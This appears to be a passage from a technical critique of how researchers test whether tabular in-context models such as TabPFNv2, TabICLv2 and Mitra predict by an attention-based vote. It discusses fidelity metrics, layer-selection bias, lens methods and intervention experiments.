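| Kendall's τ | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Average KL divergence | 0.36 | 0.004 |
| Labels that agree | 4 of 4 | 4 of 6 |

Only KL divergence detects the wrong confidence in the first example. But it barely detects the disagreements in the second, because going from 0.55 to 0.45 is a small change in probability. So KL divergence and label agreement complement each other.

The audit does not report KL divergence, but its log losses allow a rough estimate. If the head's probabilities are correct, so that the true class of each row is $c$ with probability $p_c$, the surrogate's expected log loss exceeds the head's by $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$. Subtracting the log losses gives about 0.30 for TabPFNv2's vote and 0.76 for TabICLv2's prototype rule. By this estimate, the vote's probabilities are about as far from the head's as in the first worked example, and the prototype rule's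 are further off, although that rule agrees with its network on more labels.

Rank correlation also has problems when there are many classes, because most of the probabilities are close to zero and the ranks of 0.001 and 0.002 count as much as any others. This may be why the vote on MIC has an $r$ of 0.974 but a $\rho$ of only 0.727. Pooling probabilities across classes can also inflate $\rho$. If there are two classes and both rules always favour the same one, every majority-class probability ranks above every minority-class probability, and $\rho$ is about 0.75 even if the rules are otherwise unrelated.

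kNN with five neighbours and two classes can return only six different probabilities, so many rows will tie. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026), which correlates diagnostics with the performance of a different kind of surrogate, gives tied values the average of the ranks they occupy. Otherwise the rows' storage order would break the ties and could create a spurious correlation.

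*Per-class correlation* computes $r$ across the rows for one class at a time. A surrogate therefore gets no benefit from knowing only which classes are common, and the measure can show when a surrogate tracks the head on common classes but not on a rare one. The correlation is undefined if either the surrogate or the head gives the class the same probability on every row, and it is unstable if the class is very rare.

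### Softmax outputs and neighbours' labels

Researchers compared the probabilities of image networks with those of nearest-neighbour rules some years before anyone did so for tabular data. In *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) replaced some of the training labels with random ones and examined the trained networks' outputs on test images. If a share $\gamma$ of the labels is replaced at random from $L$ classes, a typical neighbourhood in the training data contains the correct label with frequency $1 - \gamma + \gamma/L$ and each other label with frequency $\gamma/L$. For CIFAR-10 with 30% noise, these frequencies are 0.73 and 0.03. The networks' highest output probabilities were about as large as the predicted frequency of the correct label, and the researchers concluded that a network's output in effect encodes the label distribution among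 nearby training examples.

But these frequencies are also the correct probabilities. When 30% of labels are random, a picture of a cat is labelled "cat" 73% of the time. Any classifier that learned well-calibrated probabilities from the noisy data would return the same numbers, whether or not it relied on neighbours. The comparison also uses medians over many test images, which could match even if the network and the neighbours disagreed about which images were uncertain.

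### Kernel surrogates and the case against Pearson's r

*Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at which correlation to use. Its surrogates predict from a weighted sum of similarities between a new input and every training example. Most measure similarity with a version of the *neural tangent kernel*, which treats two inputs as similar if small changes to the network's weights would affect its outputs on both in the same way. One surrogate uses only the final-layer activations, as the readouts in the audit do.

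They object to Pearson's $r$ because it can be high for two unrelated models. If two independent models are nearly always right on a balanced two-class problem and return values close to 0 or 1 with a little noise, their outputs form two tight clusters near $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, so $r$ is close to 1. Kendall's $\tau$ would be only about 0.5, because half of all pairs of examples have one member in each cluster and both models rank them in the same order, while the order within a cluster is random.

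How much this matters depends on accuracy. If the noise is negligible and the two models have accuracies $a$ and $b$, then $r = (2a - 1)(2b - 1)$. This gives 0.96 when both are 99% accurate, but only 0.43 at the average accuracies of TabPFNv2 and its vote. Independent errors therefore don't explain the vote's correlation of 0.89. Shared difficulty might explain more of it, since unrelated models tend to be unsure about the same rows.

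Engel and colleagues chose Kendall's $\tau$, and computed it on the probability of the correct class. With the best-performing kernel, they found values between 0.70 and 0.88 for eight combinations of network and dataset. Here are three of their kernels on an image network, ResNet18, and on BERT, which had to judge whether sentences were grammatical:

| Network | Similarity measure | Accuracy difference (pp) | Kendall's τ | Shared-error rate |
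|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Trace tangent kernel | −0.30 | 0.776 | 0.75 |
| ResNet18 | Projected pseudo tangent kernel | −0.30 | 0.407 | 0.71 |
| ResNet18 | Final-layer activations | −0.20 | 0.630 | 0.73 |
| BERT | Trace tangent kernel | +0.1 | 0.809 | 0.67 |
| BERT | Projected pseudo tangent kernel | +0.5 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| BERT | Final-layer activations | −0.1 | 0.52 | 0.91 |

The shared-error rate is the fraction of inputs misclassified by either the network or the surrogate on which both return the same wrong label. On ResNet18, two surrogates with identical accuracy differ greatly in $\tau$, so the correlation adds information that accuracy doesn't capture. But on BERT, $\tau$ and the shared-error rate rank the three surrogates in opposite orders. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to say which kernel is best, and they call for better measures.

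Their choice of $\tau$ has other drawbacks. A perfect $\tau$ guarantees only that some increasing function converts the surrogate's probabilities into the network's, so it does not measure calibration. Using the probability of the correct class requires the true labels and ignores how the surrogate divides the remaining probability among the other classes. Using the class that the network predicts would better fit the aim of explaining the network.

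A surrogate can have a $\tau$ well above zero even when it usually predicts a different label from the network. Engel and colleagues used deliberately corrupted data to train a network to give a particular label to any image with a yellow square on it. On test images with the square, the surrogate based on final-layer activations was 81 percentage points less accurate than the network and shared none of its errors, but $\tau$ was 0.454.

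They also found that surrogates trained on the network's outputs often matched it less well than surrogates trained on the true labels. For the trace tangent kernel on ResNet18, $\tau$ was 0.776 with the true labels and 0.442 with the network's outputs. They suspect the network and the surrogate become more alike when both solve the same training problem. If so, some of the correlation comes from the shared labels, and a second network trained separately on the same data would be a useful comparison.

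*Faithful to What?* (2025) makes a similar comparison for networks that predict numbers. For each dataset, it compares a network, a linear surrogate trained to imitate it, and a linear model trained directly on the data. The paper concludes that a surrogate's fidelity reflects its alignment with the network, not the structure of the task, so a surrogate that closely matches the network may not predict well.

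## Comparing layers: what goes wrong when the best-agreeing layer is chosen

A surrogate readout's score depends on which layer supplies its inputs. TabPFNv2's vote uses layer 9, and TabICLv2's prototype rule uses the last layer. A *layer sweep* applies the same readout at every layer and compares the results. The sweep takes little compute, because a single run of the network produces the activations and attention weights of all its layers. But researchers may be tempted to pick the highest-scoring layer and report its score as a finding.

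Biloš and colleagues ran several sweeps on their 49 datasets. Here are three of them, with layers numbered from 0 to 11:

| Layer | TabPFNv2: linear probe accuracy | TabICLv2: kNN agreement with head | TabICLv2: prototype accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.307 | 0.885 | 0.761 |
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.885 | 0.772 |
| 2 | 0.287 | 0.890 | 0.790 |
| 3 | 0.446 | 0.886 | 0.804 |
| 4 | 0.522 | 0.897 | 0.814 |
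| 5 | 0.445 | 0.894 | 0.823 |
| 6 | 0.460 | 0.901 | 0.830 |
| 7 | 0.470 | 0.902 | 0.828 |
| 8 | 0.467 | 0.923 | 0.834 |
| 9 | 0.780 | 0.924 | 0.846 |
| 10 | 0.798 | 0.935 | 0.852 |
| 11 | 0.602 | 0.936 | 0.854 |

The linear probe on TabPFNv2 does badly up to layer 8, gains 31 points at layer 9 and loses 20 at the last layer. The gain doesn't depend much on how the probe was fitted, since it stayed between 29 and 32 points when Biloš and colleagues varied the regularisation strength from 0.01 to 100. On TabICLv2, both readouts do fairly well from the start and improve slowly.

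### The winner's score is too high

Suppose that a readout agrees with the native head equally often at all $m$ layers, with true agreement $p$. On $n$ test points, each layer's measured agreement has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Some layers will be lucky and others unlucky, and choosing the highest score means choosing a lucky one. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the winner's expected score is

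$$p + c_m \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $c_m$ is the expected maximum of $m$ standard normal variables. For 12 layers, $c_m$ is 1.63. With $p = 0.85$ and 100 test points, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, so the winner will appear to agree on about 90.8% of inputs, which is 5.8 points too high. With 1,000 test points, the inflation is 1.8 points.

Errors in real layers are correlated because the layers share the same test points and each layer adds to the activations of the one before. A test point that is hard at layer 8 will usually be hard at layer 9. If the errors of every pair of layers have correlation $\rho$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With 100 test points, it falls from 5.8 points with independent errors to 2.6 points with $\rho = 0.8$.

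More choices have the opposite effect. Biloš and colleagues considered votes at different layers of Mitra, in two released versions of the model, with attention either averaged over all columns or taken from the label slot alone. Twelve layers, two versions and two ways of reading attention make 48 candidates, for which $c_m$ is about 2.2. Choosing the best of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, as Han and colleagues did, raises $c_m$ to about 3.

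Choosing the best-agreeing layer inflates the audit's agreement more when the choice is made separately for each dataset than when one layer is chosen for all of them. The 49 datasets have about 10,000 query rows in one split. If the true agreement were 0.85 everywhere and the errors were independent, choosing one layer by its average over the datasets would inflate that average by less than 1 point. Choosing separately for each dataset would inflate it by more than 4 points, because many of the datasets have only 100 or 200 query rows. The audit uses one layer per network for its main results, so this inflation can't explain much of its high agreement.

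The problem is well known in other fields. Kriegeskorte and colleagues (2009) called it double dipping in *Circular Analysis in Systems Neuroscience*. For example, a researcher might search a brain scan for the region that responds most strongly to a stimulus, then use the same scan to report how strongly that region responds. In machine learning, Cawley and Talbot (2010) found in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* that the bias from choosing a model's settings and scoring it on the same data can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

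The simplest remedy is to choose the layer on one set of rows and score it on another. If there are too few rows for that, *nested cross-validation* makes better use of them. It splits the rows into, say, five parts, chooses the layer using four of them, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been used once for scoring. If the readout needs fitting, as a linear probe does, a second round of cross-validation within the four parts chooses the layer. Different rounds may choose different layers, so the score is for the whole procedure of choosing and applying a layer. For a claim about a network in general, it is better to choose the layer on some datasets and score it on others.

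Publishing the scores of all the layers also helps. In the version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers, Biloš and colleagues found that a vote's correlation with the model's predictions was 0.73 at layer 9, as low as −0.52 elsewhere, and below zero at five of the twelve layers. The layer 9 score alone might look like partial support for a vote, but a reader who sees all twelve scores is unlikely to conclude that this network predicts by a vote at layer 9.

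### Agreement often rises towards the output

Rescoring the best-agreeing layer on fresh test rows corrects its score, but doesn't show whether the network makes its decision there. kNN on TabICLv2 agrees with the head most often at the last layer, at a rate of 0.936. With thousands of test rows, that layer's lead is probably not luck, but TabICLv2 may still make its decision at an earlier layer.

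The rest of the kNN curve suggests continuous refinement rather than a sudden late change, and Biloš and colleagues read it the same way. kNN on the raw columns already agrees with TabICLv2 on 81.7% of labels, and kNN at layer 0 agrees on 88.5%, so more than half of the improvement over the raw columns is in place after the first of the twelve layers. A linear probe is already 81.2% accurate on the input to these layers and reaches 85.9% at the end.

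The last layer has an advantage that has little to do with where the network makes a decision. The native head reads only the last layer's activations, so two query rows with the same activations there must get the same prediction. Two rows with the same activations at layer 3 could still get different predictions, because later layers process them further and the network may also use information that the readout ignores. The closer a readout is to the head, the less it has to leave out. High agreement at the last layer is relevant to what the head does with its input, but it is weak evidence of which layers produced that input.

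The geometry of late layers can favour distance-based readouts in particular. In *When Does Depth Help?*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how far each query row's activations move from one layer to the next. In TabICLv2, 84% of the total movement occurs in the last quarter of the steps, although kNN agreement hardly changes there. In TabPFN-3, they compared each query row's similarity to its two nearest class means. The difference between the two similarities stays small through most of the network and grows mainly near the output, although a linear probe can already read the classes well by layer 2. A prototype rule could therefore work best at the end because the classes move apart there, long after most of the network's answers are in effect fixed.

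Agreement doesn't always rise with depth. On TabPFNv2, the linear probe does much worse at the last layer than at the two before it, which causes a different problem when comparing rival rules.

### Mitra: different measures choose different layers

Biloš and colleagues place Mitra's vote at layer 9, and say that the linear probe peaks there as well. These are the last six layers of the first released version, on the 45 datasets they used for the sweep:

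| Layer | Linear probe accuracy | Prototype accuracy | kNN accuracy | kNN agreement with head | Vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.763 | 0.845 | not reported |
| 8 | 0.771 | 0.745 | 0.759 | 0.836 | 0.778 |
| 9 | 0.777 | 0.742 | 0.759 | 0.831 | 0.779 |
| 10 | 0.718 | 0.684 | 0.704 | 0.750 | 0.777 |
| 11 | 0.753 | 0.739 | 0.769 | 0.830 | about 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.676 | 0.683 | 0.733 | 0.777 | 0.778 |

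The probe is most accurate at layer 9, the prototype rule at layer 7 and kNN at layer 11. The best layer can also depend on the measure, since kNN agrees with the head most often at layer 7. The vote is almost equally accurate at layers 8, 9, 10 and 12. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points are too small to choose between these layers on a benchmark of this size, so it would be fairer to say that the vote works at several late layers than to single out layer 9.

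In Mitra 1.1, the vote works best at layer 12 and is 7.7 points less accurate at layer 9. The probe still peaks at layer 9, where its accuracy is 0.784, compared with 0.673 at layer 12. Biloš and colleagues explain that they use the first version of Mitra in the main text so that layer 9 can serve for both the vote and the probe. Because the agreement between the two measures helped determine which version they featured, it is only weak evidence that votes and probes work best at the same place in the network.

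The audit numbers Mitra's layers from 1 to 12 and TabPFNv2's from 0 to 11, so layer 9 appears to be the ninth layer of Mitra but the tenth of TabPFNv2.

### Scoring rival rules at an unsuitable layer

A comparison between readouts can go wrong if any of them is applied at an unsuitable layer. In the audit's main comparison on TabPFNv2, part of a test that moves readouts between networks, the vote reads layer 9, while the linear head, kNN and the prototype rule all read layer 11. The vote reaches 80.4% accuracy and the linear head 61.7%. Layer 11 suits TabICLv2, but on TabPFNv2 the linear probe's accuracy drops from 79.8% at layer 10 to 60.2% at layer 11.

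At layer 10, the linear probe comes within 0.6 points of the vote. This doesn't show that the probe is as good as the vote, because the two figures may not come from the same rows and the audit doesn't report how often the probe agrees with TabPFNv2's head. But the gap of about 19 points between the vote and a linear readout mostly reflects the choice of layer. The audit doesn't give the prototype rule's accuracy at layers 9 and 10, which are the figures needed for a comparison with the vote.

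Something similar happens with Mitra. On the 45 datasets, the vote at layer 9 leads kNN at the same layer by 2.0 points, kNN at layer 11 by 1.0, and the linear probe by only 0.2. In the main comparison on 49 datasets, the linear head (0.776) appears to be 3.9 points behind the vote (0.815). But the reported accuracies of the native head, the vote, kNN and the prototype rule are each about 3 points higher on 49 datasets than on 45, while the linear readout's is unchanged, so its figure may come from the smaller set. If so, most of the vote's lead over the linear readout comes from comparing accuracies measured on different sets of datasets.

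A fair comparison would choose each rule's layer by the same procedure, on the same selection rows, and then score every rule on fresh rows. Scoring the rules on the same rows used to choose their layers would favour the rules whose scores vary most from layer to layer.

### Choosing a layer on independent grounds

One can also choose the layer without measuring agreement. For TabPFNv2, Biloš and colleagues looked for the layer with the sharpest attention between rows, which was layer 9 on all 49 datasets. They confirmed this with the entropy of the attention weights, which is low when a few rows get most of the attention. It averages 1.76 at layer 9, compared with 3.13 at layer 0. Neither quantity uses the native head's predictions or the true labels of the query rows, so this choice does not inflate the vote's agreement. The criterion also suits a vote, because a layer that picks out particular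 rows is a better candidate for looking up their labels than one that averages over all rows.

Choosing the layer with the sharpest attention doesn't fully settle where to take the vote, though. The vote's correlation with TabPFNv2's probabilities is low through layer 8, jumps at layer 9 and remains high through layer 11. Attention is sharpest at layer 9, but the vote also works at layers 10 and 11, so the correlations give no reason to prefer layer 9. In the version of TabPFNv2 that predicts numbers, attention is sharpest at layers 6 and 7 on most datasets, but Biloš and colleagues still take the vote from layer 9. Applying the rule consistently would have meant taking the vote from layer 6 or 7, or at least reporting it there as well.

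Choosing the layer by an independent criterion can also understate a rival rule's accuracy. The vote's accuracy of 0.470 on TabICLv2 comes from the layer with the sharpest attention on each dataset. Attention is diffuse throughout that network, so this choice of layer is rather arbitrary. With the most accurate layer instead, the vote reaches 0.601. That is still 26 points below the native head, so the vote fails on TabICLv2 either way, but the 0.470 figure overstates how badly.

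### A best layer that lowers accuracy

Biloš and colleagues ran the same experiment, which the audit calls a best-layer transplant, on TabPFNv2. For each dataset, they chose the layer where the prototype rule had the highest held-out accuracy. Surprisingly, the average accuracy fell from 0.523 at layer 11 to 0.305.

The best-agreeing layer can't average 22 points below layer 11 if it is chosen and scored on the same rows, with layer 11 among the candidates. It would then do at least as well as layer 11 on every dataset, so its average would be at least 0.523. The average could be lower if the chosen layer was scored on different rows, but chance would normally lower it by only a few points, because a layer must score well on the selection rows to be chosen. For the average to fall by 22 points, the selection method must have systematically favored bad layers.

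Biloš and colleagues report that the median best layer was layer 0 and say this is because TabPFNv2's representations have not yet specialised there. This explains why layer 0 has low accuracy, but not why a layer with low accuracy was chosen as best.

A possible explanation is that they chose the layer on context rows. The activations of these rows contain their own labels, even if some of the rows are held out when computing the class means. At layer 0, a label has just entered the network and may be very easy to read off, so a prototype rule could look almost perfect on context rows. It would then fail on query rows, which have no labels. The figure of 0.305 fits this explanation, since it is very close to the linear probe's accuracy at layer 0 (0.307) and far below the 0.499 from always choosing the most common class.

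Only checking the code could confirm this. Until someone does, the drop to 0.305 shouldn't count as evidence that TabPFNv2 has no layer where a prototype rule works.

### What the jump at layer 9 measures

The labels in context rows may also affect the linear probe. Up to layer 8, the probe's accuracy on TabPFNv2 is below 0.499 at every layer but one. A probe that finds no useful information should learn to guess the most common class and score about 0.5. Its accuracy of 0.287 at layer 2 suggests that the probe learned a pattern in the rows it was fitted on that did not hold in the rows it was tested on.

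In their main text, Biloš and colleagues say they fitted the probe on context rows and tested it on query rows, but in an appendix they say they divided the context rows into a fitting part and a test part. The low scores are more consistent with the main text. A probe fitted on context rows can learn where the network stores each row's own label. Query rows have no label stored there, so the probe's output on them is more or less arbitrary.

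In another experiment that supports this, they fitted a new head with one hidden layer to the context-row activations from TabPFNv2's last layer. It was only 59.8% accurate on query rows. TabPFNv2's own head also has one hidden layer and takes the same query activations as input, but it is about 85% accurate, so a small network can extract the information from them. The small number of rows used for fitting could explain part of the failure, but a linear probe fitted on similarly few rows is close to 80% accurate at layer 10. The activations of context rows and query rows probably differ too much at the last layer for a head fitted on one to work on the other.

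If this is right, the jump at layer 9 shows when query rows start to resemble labelled context rows, which may be well after the network has computed most of what it needs to classify them. That would fit the vote hypothesis, since a layer that attends sharply to a few context rows and copies their contents into the query row would produce such a jump. But it would undermine the claim that TabPFNv2 has little readable information about the class before layer 9.

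Fitting the probe on rows that went through the network as queries would test this. Two other studies of tabular models did roughly this because of the same concern about labels in the context rows.

### Decodable and aligned with the head

These studies rely on a distinction from work on language models. A class is *decodable* at a layer if some readout fitted to that layer can recover it. The layer is *aligned* with the native head if the head can recover the class without adjustment. A class may be decodable at a layer that is not aligned with the head.

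To measure alignment, researchers use the *logit lens*, which a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced in 2020. If $g$ is the native head and $z^{(\ell)}$ holds the activations at layer $\ell$, the logit lens computes

$$\hat{p}^{(\ell)} = g\big(z^{(\ell)}\big)$$

In effect, it removes all the layers after $\ell$ and applies the head directly to the activations at $\ell$. This is possible whenever the activations have the same length at every layer, but the head was not trained on activations from early layers. A bad prediction could mean that the information is missing, or just that the network stores it in different directions there.

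Belrose and colleagues (2023) found the logit lens unreliable for this reason and proposed the *tuned lens*, which first translates the activations:

$$\hat{p}^{(\ell)} = g\big(A_\ell\, z^{(\ell)} + b_\ell\big)$$

The tuned lens uses a separate matrix $A_\ell$ and vector $b_\ell$ for each layer, fitted so that the output comes as close as possible to the network's own final probabilities. A linear probe is usually trained to predict the true labels instead. The tuned lens is closer to a test of fidelity because it should learn the network's mistakes as well as its correct predictions.

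The logit lens is the native head at the last layer, so the two must agree there on every input, which provides a built-in check. Biloš and colleagues describe a sweep on TabICLv2 that decodes each layer's activations through the final output component, but agreement at the last layer is only 46.8%. The numbers must therefore come from a different readout, presumably the attention-weighted vote, which they computed in the equivalent experiment on predicting numbers.

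In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) applied both ideas to six tabular models, including TabPFNv2 and the original TabICL. Their main results come from 49 two-class tasks (not the audit's 49 datasets). They kept each network fixed and trained a separate copy of its head for each layer, using synthetic tables like those used to train TabICL. This is a harder test than fitting a probe to each table, because the same head has to work on tables it wasn't trained on. It can succeed only if the layer represents classes in much the same way whatever the table is about.

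In all six models, the retrained heads predicted well from early layers, while the original head generally needed later ones. In TabPFNv2 and TabPFN-2.5, the original head kept improving after the retrained heads had levelled off. Rezaei Balef and colleagues conclude that the later layers partly serve to convert the activations into a form the original head can use. This is the best evidence that TabPFNv2 has readable class information well before layer 9, and that the audit's probe failed to detect it.

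They also fitted linear probes on query rows at one layer and tested them at another. Probes from early layers worked better on later layers than the other way round, which suggests that later layers keep the earlier information and add to it. If so, a readout fitted at layer 4 may do well at layer 9 even if layer 9 has no special role.

Decodability is also limited as evidence, because a retrained head with a hidden layer can do some computation of its own. A good prediction from layer 3 shows that the remaining computation is small enough for the new head to do, but the network itself may not have made that prediction yet at that layer.

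### TabPFN-3's own vote at every layer

TabPFN-3 is a useful test of what a layer sweep can reveal because it votes by design, and only after the last of its 24 layers. Gong and colleagues applied the network's own decoder, with its weights unchanged, to the activations of every layer on 72 classification tasks. They also fitted a separate linear readout for each layer on half of the query rows and tested it on the other half.

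| Readout | Accuracy at layer 2 | Accuracy at layer 23 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3's own decoder | 80.4% | 87.4% | 7.0 pp |
| Linear readout fitted to the layer | 82.2% | 85.6% | 3.4 pp |

At layer 2, the fitted readout does better than the decoder, so some of the information there is decodable but not aligned with the decoder. At layer 23, the decoder does better. Fitted readouts gain 3.4 points (95% interval 2.1 to 4.8), which indicates that the later layers do more than translate the activations for the decoder. However, the log loss of the fitted readouts barely changes, while the decoder's falls from 0.490 to 0.284.

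The fitted readouts do not measure all the information in a layer. At layer 23, the decoder extracts 1.8 points more from the same network than the fitted readout does, probably because the readout learned from only half of the query rows of one task. The fitted readout may also fall short at layer 2, in which case more than 82.2% is decodable there.

The decoder's vote at layer 2 is 80.4% accurate, 7.0 points below the network's actual accuracy, although we know that no final vote takes place at that layer. TabPFNv2's vote at layer 9 is 5.0 points below its native head. The benchmarks differ, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but a vote can evidently come fairly close to a network's accuracy even twenty layers away from the layer where the final vote takes place. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that the network votes at the layer in question.

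### When individual predictions settle

These curves all average over inputs, but different inputs may need different numbers of layers. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) therefore measured a *prediction depth* for each image. They ran kNN on the layers of image classifiers and recorded the first layer where kNN gave the network's final answer and kept giving it at all later layers. Images with a greater prediction depth tended to be harder for the network.

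Gong and colleagues used the same idea on TabPFN-3, with the network's own decoder in place of kNN. If $\hat{y}_i^{(\ell)}$ is the predicted class of query row $i$ at layer $\ell$, the prediction settles at

$$s_i = \min\big\{\ell : \hat{y}_i^{(k)} = \hat{y}_i^{(23)} \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\big\}$$

The decoder is the better choice for measuring prediction depth because it must agree with the network at the last layer. kNN on TabICLv2 still disagrees with the head on 6.4% of rows there, so those rows would have no prediction depth.

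Across 272 datasets, 72.2% of predictions had settled by layer 9 of TabPFN-3. Another 15.8% left their final class and later returned to it, 11.1% settled on it at an intermediate or late layer, and 1.0% switched repeatedly. Predictions tended to change more for ambiguous rows, which have a close neighbour from another class in the original table. Accuracy also rose most on these rows between layer 9 and the end, although the network corrected a smaller share of its early mistakes on them than on clear-cut rows.

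The settled rows make the differences between layers in a sweep look smaller than they are. Suppose a readout matches the head on all of the settled 72.2% of rows at two different layers, and its total agreement is 90% at one and 95% at the other. On the remaining 27.8% of rows, its agreement is then 64% and 82%, respectively. Only these rows distinguish the two layers, and because there are far fewer of them, the measured difference is less certain than the total number of test rows suggests. Reporting agreement on these rows separately would show both the larger gap and the smaller sample, provided that the researcher identifies the rows without using the readout under test.

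The network can also keep processing an input after its class has settled. In TabPFN-3, the activations of rows that settled by layer 9 kept changing substantially, especially near the output.

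## Intervening on the network's internal components

The comparisons so far all leave the network unchanged. They can refute a rule, but they can't show that the head's prediction depends on the component the rule uses. TabPFNv2's attention at layer 9 might track its predictions because the network uses that attention to count labels. Or earlier layers might already have determined the class, and this could drive both the attention and the prediction. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing the component and measuring the effect on the network's own output.

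### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is *necessary* for a prediction if destroying it makes the prediction fail. It is *sufficient* if keeping it preserves the prediction even when everything else that could carry information about the class is scrambled.

A component can be necessary or sufficient without being both. Suppose two attention heads each carry a full copy of the vote. Destroying one of them changes nothing, so neither is necessary, although either would be sufficient. Now suppose layer 0 converts the table into a format that all later layers rely on. Destroying layer 0 ruins every prediction, so it is necessary, but it doesn't determine which class the network predicts.

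The claim that a network in effect predicts by a vote implies that whatever the vote leaves out makes little difference, so it mainly requires evidence that the vote is sufficient. Evidence that the vote is necessary shows only that the vote, or something correlated with it, is one of the steps in the prediction.

### Flattening the attention at layer 9

Biloš and colleagues tested whether the attention weights at layer 9 of TabPFNv2 are necessary by replacing each one with $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of context rows. Every query row then receives the same average of the value vectors, and the vote for each class is its share of the context rows. Accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.488.

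The paper describes the accuracy after flattening layer 9 as the majority-class level, which is 0.498 on the benchmark. But that figure covers all 49 datasets, and the intervention covers only ten. A better comparison is another of the paper's experiments, which also used ten datasets and had the same starting accuracy of 0.874. In that experiment, TabPFNv2 scored 0.497 with shuffled context labels. Flattening layer 9 therefore seems to lower accuracy about as much as shuffling the labels.

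This is the audit's best evidence for the vote. If the query row's activations already contained a finished prediction that the head could use before layer 9, flattening the attention should have done much less harm. But the result doesn't show what the attention carries. Flattening it would cause the same failure whether layer 9 copies labels to the query row or copies some mixture of labels and features that later layers turn into a class.

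Flattening layer 9 had a smaller effect on the version of TabPFNv2 that predicts numbers. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the target that the predictions explain, fell from 0.789 to 0.585. Biloš and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to this version's softer attention, which is closer to uniform to begin with. That explanation fails if the network relies on the vote, because a uniform vote gives every query row the same average target, however soft the attention was before. A network that depended entirely on a vote at layer 9 would therefore fall to an $R^2$ of about zero. Most of this network's predictive power must reach the output by another route, perhaps through layers 6 and 7, where its attention is usually sharpest.

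### Telling specific damage from general damage

Any large enough disturbance will ruin a network's predictions. In an ordinary run, attention at layer 9 is so sharp that it returns approximately the value vector of a single row. Flattening the attention replaces this with an average over hundreds of rows, an input the later layers probably never received in training. Some of the damage to the predictions might come from this unfamiliar input rather than from the missing vote.

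Researchers studying language models found that probes could read a great deal of information from them, but this did not show that the models used it. Inferring use from a successful probe is also common in work on models for tabular data. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) gave TabPFNv2 tables in which the target was $a \cdot b + c$, and found that a linear probe could recover the product from the middle layers. They call this strong evidence that the model builds its answer in the mathematical order of operations, but they never removed the product to see whether the answer changed.

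*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to remove a property from a network's activations and test the effect on its predictions. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations, then projects the activations onto the directions the classifier does not use. If the classifier has weights $W$ and the projection is $P$, then $WPz = 0$ for every activation vector $z$. A new classifier may still be able to predict the property from other directions, so the method repeats these steps until no new classifier does better than guessing the most common value. It then passes the resulting activations to the model's own output layer.

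They applied the method to BERT's final activations and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before any removal, BERT predicted it 94% of the time, because the words were visible in the input. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after random removal | Word accuracy after targeted removal |
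|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 585 | 89.5% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 264 | 92.3% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe identified phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, yet removing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal. High probe accuracy at layer 9 of TabPFNv2 is therefore weak evidence that the network uses what the probe finds there.

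The random control matters just as much. Removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 87 points, but it took out 738 of the model's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions lowered accuracy by 82 points. Only about 5 points of the loss are specific to grammatical relations, which is weak support for Elazar and colleagues' conclusion that this information is important for predicting words. The evidence for coarse part of speech is much stronger, since targeted removal lowered accuracy by 32 points and random removal by 4.

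They also checked whether they had removed more than they intended by giving the model the property back as an extra input and retraining its output layer. Accuracy returned to more than 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%. The method is still limited to removing what a linear classifier can find.

The layer 9 experiment has no control of this kind. One control could flatten TabPFNv2's attention at each of the other layers and compare the losses. Another could give each query row the attention weights of a different query row, so that attention stays as sharp as before but points at the wrong context rows. If the network then predicted the labels of those rows, its predictions would be changing with the redirected vote, which is much harder to explain as general damage than a collapse in accuracy is.

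### Knocking out MLPs and single heads

Biloš and colleagues also removed MLPs from TabPFNv2 by setting their output weights to zero. They report that removing the MLP at any one of the twelve layers lowers accuracy from 0.874 to 0.415, and conclude that attention at layer 9 is only one part of a working circuit. On these figures, removing any one MLP lowers accuracy slightly more than removing the vote.

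Another of their tables conflicts with this. It covers eleven datasets, with a starting accuracy of 0.907, and lists the accuracy lost when each layer's MLP is removed. The loss is 48.1 points for layer 0, about 20 each for layers 5 and 6, 8.9 for layer 7, 6.3 for layer 9, and at most 3 for any other layer. According to the audit's closing discussion, knockouts likewise reduce accuracy only slightly at almost every layer.

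The second table supposedly gives the accuracy of a linear probe retrained at layer 9 after each knockout, but it seems more likely to show the accuracy of the whole network. It lists losses of 1.5 and 2.9 points from removing the MLPs in layers 10 and 11, which can't affect activations at layer 9. The discrepancy may therefore not come from a difference in what the tables measure. The single figure of 0.415 might instead come from removing all twelve MLPs at once, or only the most important one, since the average loss in the second table is 9.5 points, far below 46.

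On either reading, the vote is only part of the mechanism. The MLP in layer 0 is at least as necessary as the attention at layer 9, though nobody thinks TabPFNv2 chooses its answer in layer 0. Showing that a component is necessary therefore doesn't establish whether it performs the readout or prepares the input to it.

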